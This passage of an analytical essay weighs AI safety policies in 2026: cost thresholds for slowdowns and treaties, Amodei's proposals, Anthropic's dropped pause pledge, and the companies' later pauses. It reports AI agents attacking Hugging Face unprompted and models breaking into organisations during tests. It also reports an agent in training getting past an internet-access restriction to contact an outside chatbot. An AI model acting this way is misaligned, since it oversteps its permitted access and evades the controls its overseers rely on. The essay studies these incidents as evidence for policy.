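Astronomers could reasonably wait because they would learn from their telescopes, years before 2032, whether the asteroid would hit Earth. If they could have learned this only in 2031, and a mission to deflect the asteroid took five years to prepare, somebody would have had to decide about the mission while the chance of impact was still 2%. With AI, the dispute is about whether researchers will learn how a superintelligence would behave before someone builds one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long period in which to find out. If they are wrong, calling the risk speculative is no reason to delay.

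Narayanan and Kapoor see little use in planning for a world beyond the one they describe. They compare it to planning for computers at the start of the industrial revolution. The AI Futures Project answers that if the crisis is fifty years away, it will be a problem for our children, who may resent us for doing nothing, as people now resent earlier generations for overusing antibiotics. It accepts that preparing becomes less useful the further away the danger is. Its argument supports cheap early steps better than expensive ones. The project estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor are "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

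### Policies that assume a date

In a report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by whether they depend on when AGI arrives. Some are worth having whether it arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through some quite different technology. These include technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track their progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. Other policies depend on the date. Officials who impose strict safety requirements in the near future are assuming that AGI will come soon, while those who wait to see what happens to jobs are assuming that it will come later. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state these assumptions openly and review their policies as evidence comes in.

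They also think different policies should respond to different evidence. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on employment and wages, but governments must start preparing before layoffs begin because building retraining programmes and improving unemployment insurance takes years. Support for AI research should continue whatever the date.

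The last recommendation, steady support for more powerful AI, shows why a policy that suits every timeline may still depend on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. Sarma and colleagues can call it robust because they assume that continued American leadership in AI is desirable. Soares would presumably consider it harmful whether AGI was four years away or forty.

### What costly proposals require

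Auditors are worth their cost at almost any estimate of the risk, but the case for a slowdown or a halt depends much more on the estimate. Suppose that each year of delay costs the United States $1 trillion and that the delayed AI would halve death rates, as in one of Jones's examples. About three million Americans die each year, so each year of delay would also mean about 1.5 million deaths that the AI would have prevented. The table gives the lowest chance of extinction at which each measure is worth its cost, again valuing a life at $7 million. This is the chance people would face if nobody took the measure.

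| Measure | If it removes half of the risk | If it removes a tenth | If it removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors and experts for ten years | 0.0002% | 0.0009% | 0.009% |
| One-year slowdown, money only | 0.09% | 0.4% | 4% |
| One-year slowdown, cures delayed too | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| Ten-year halt, money only | 0.9% | 4% | 43% |
| Ten-year halt, cures delayed too | 10% | 50% | Never worth it |

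The costs are invented, and the sums count only Americans alive now. They also treat a 90-year-old's death from heart disease as equal to a child's death in a catastrophe, which makes delay look worse than it would under most people's values. Still, the table shows that someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could favor or oppose a ten-year halt, depending on how well they think it would work and whether they expect AI to cure diseases soon.

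Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence. Their credence in doom is far above every threshold in the table except the last, so they only need to show that a treaty would work moderately well. People with lower estimates need to be much more confident that it would work. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on agreements about nuclear missiles. Anthropic said this would require all the leading AI companies to take part and a credible way of checking that they had stopped, but it gave few details.

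Whether an AI treaty is worthwhile depends more on the chance that every country complies than on anything else. Suppose a treaty would remove 80% of the risk if every country complied, but would increase the risk by 20% if one cheated, because a less careful builder would get there first. With a 70% chance that everyone complies, the treaty removes half of the risk on average. With a 30% chance, it removes only a tenth, and a ten-year halt that delays cures is then justified only if the chance of extinction is at least 50%, instead of 10%. Below a 20% chance of full compliance, the treaty does more harm than good.

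Opponents of an AI treaty doubt that anyone could enforce it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They say AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. Supporters can answer that training the most advanced models still takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find than a copied file. This argument applies better to stopping new frontier models than to controlling existing ones, and it weakens as training becomes cheaper.

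A halt would also hurt some people more than others. AI companies and their investors would lose money, as would people who hoped to work in the industry, and patients would wait longer for any treatments AI might have discovered. Any benefit would go to everyone, including people in countries that never agreed to share these losses.

Limits on open models need a different calculation because they mostly delay public access to dangerous AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a limit keeps an AI that could help make a pandemic virus out of public hands for six more months, and the chance of an attack is 1% a year once people have it. The limit would prevent half a percentage point of risk in total. Screening DNA orders would prevent that much every year if it halved the yearly chance of an attack. The limit would prevent more risk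 if open models fell years behind instead of months.

Most limits on open models would burden startups, independent researchers and countries without a leading AI company. The AI Futures Project says it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone, and it thinks hardly any safety group wants that. It expects the big companies to build dangerously capable AI first, and would rather restrict them or have the United States and China agree to slow down together. It thinks this would reduce both the concentration of power and the danger of losing control of AI.

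### How Amodei came to favor slowing down

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for modest rules in January 2026 and for a slower industry in September. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he criticised "doomerism", which includes the belief that doom is inevitable. He thought that people who argue for near-certain doom mistake a vague theory for proof and assume that an AI must pursue a single narrow goal, whereas real models have a confusing mixture of humanlike motives. But he thought the danger was real because these motives are unpredictable. An AI could, for example, pick up the idea of rebellion from science fiction or take a moral principle to an extreme. He wrote that people can see that a capable AI with poor controls could be dangerous without knowing exactly how harm would happen or being certain that it will.

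A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of the essay, objected that the single-minded AI is a conclusion pessimists have argued for carefully, not a hidden assumption. This is fair to the pessimists, but it doesn't show that their argument describes the AI that companies are building.

In January Amodei wanted governments to start with limited rules. He noted that regulation coerces people who doubt the risks, and "there is some chance they are right!" He thought stronger measures should wait for stronger evidence of an imminent and specific danger. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that by June he was calling for stronger, binding rules, with compulsory testing and government power to block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high safety standards.

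Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for going further in September. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

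1. Each leading AI company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise forbid such an agreement.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

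Amodei's case for a slowdown depends on how companies would use the time. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Researchers can learn from how today's models behave, so he believes "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. On the assumptions in the table, with cures delayed, a two-year slowdown that removed half of the risk would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction were above 2%. If it removed a tenth, the chance would have to be above 10%. He doesn't show that alignment research would halve the risk. But he does recognize the harm a delay could do, since he also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

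In November, Amodei (2026) went on to propose laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listing five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on the speed at which AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models in general. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever thought otherwise.

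Some critics thought Amodei was exaggerating the danger or exploiting it. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes one reading of the September essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic sells shares to the public. It also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei does want to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so the Chinese complaint has some basis. A leading company may also gain if everyone slows down while it is ahead. These are reasons to have someone else check his claims, but they are weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

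Others found Amodei too mild. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. That question is useful because fear of China is a reason only against pausing alone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says that Anthropic understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them in its earlier warning that AI may soon improve itself.

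Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, both supported the September essay. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk expects research to continue at the same speed but thinks companies could withhold what they discover, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would protect the public from people who misuse it, but wouldn't prevent an AI from doing damage during training or testing.

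President Trump refused to slow down, and Romero quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But at the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says that it recommends steps similar to his proposal for evaluators, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The government also set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. The government therefore accepted some of the less burdensome measures, which make sense at almost any estimate of the risk, and rejected the slowdown, which makes sense only at a higher estimate. The accord is not legally binding, so companies can ignore its measures if they find them inconvenient.

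### Commitments made in advance

Amodei said in January that stronger measures should wait for stronger evidence, and in September that such evidence now existed. He hadn't said beforehand what evidence would be enough, so nobody can check whether he kept to his standard. A conditional commitment avoids this problem by specifying the evidence and the response in advance, as signposts do in Robust Decision Making. For example, a company might promise to stop training a model if the model tries to disable its monitoring during a test.

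People can agree to pause if a model fails a test even when they disagree widely about how likely it is to fail. Suppose the pause would cost 100 million dollars. For a sceptic who sees a 2% chance of failure, the expected cost is only 2 million dollars. Someone who sees an 80% chance expects the pause to happen and thinks it will be needed.

How well the promise works depends on how accurate the test is. Suppose one new model in twenty is dangerous, and the test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but fails 10% of the safe ones. A model that fails then has about a 32% chance of being dangerous, and one that passes has about a 0.6% chance. A 32% chance would justify a pause of a few months while people investigate, though perhaps not a permanent ban, since about two out of three failures would be false alarms.

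Sarma and colleagues recommend clear triggers for reviewing a policy, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that automatically lead to a particular response. AI has already passed professional examinations and many tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. It is hard to choose the right threshold in advance, and when AI reaches it, people argue about what it means.

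Their own example shows how hard the trigger is to measure. Anthropic says its model Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems. Someone could conclude that AI has passed the 50% mark, while someone else could object that writing code is the easy part of research and that people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Unless the people who set the trigger also say how to measure it, others will argue about whether it has been reached.

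### The promises and pauses of 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the AI it was building. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. If Anthropic stops and its rivals don't, it takes on most of the disadvantages of a pause while removing little of the danger, and a less careful company may take its place. But competition was always the most likely reason for wanting to break the pledge, so a pledge with an exception for competition protects people mainly when it is easy to keep. Companies would have less reason to back out if each had promised to stop provided the others did, and if an outsider could check compliance.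 The first two steps of Amodei's September plan would provide something like this.

Six months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge, both leading companies paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding successful attempts. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

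These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. They also show how much easier it is to stop after an accident than before one. Both companies paused only after their models had broken into other people's computers, and nobody was killed. For a catastrophe that leaves no second chance, a commitment to pause has to take effect on weaker evidence than an actual break-in.

OpenAI also had a rule that worked partly as intended. Its safety framework defines a "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. On 7 August, before the new model GPT-6 Astra was ready for release, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It didn't wait for proof before pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it concluded that the model had reached the level. Despite this finding, it began a limited release two days later, keeping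 the full cyberattack abilities for a small group of testers.

The companies decided for themselves when it was safe to start again. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI had resumed its largest run, an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering training, testing and the use of tools by its most capable models, and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. The August measures may have prevented something worse, so the incident doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too early. But "when we are confident" is a much vaguer condition than the ones companies set for stopping, and it leaves the decision to people who lose money every day the pause continues.

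Evaluators inside the companies could tell the public whether the promised safeguards exist before training restarts, but only if the companies let them see enough. Mowshowitz writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators full employee access, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.
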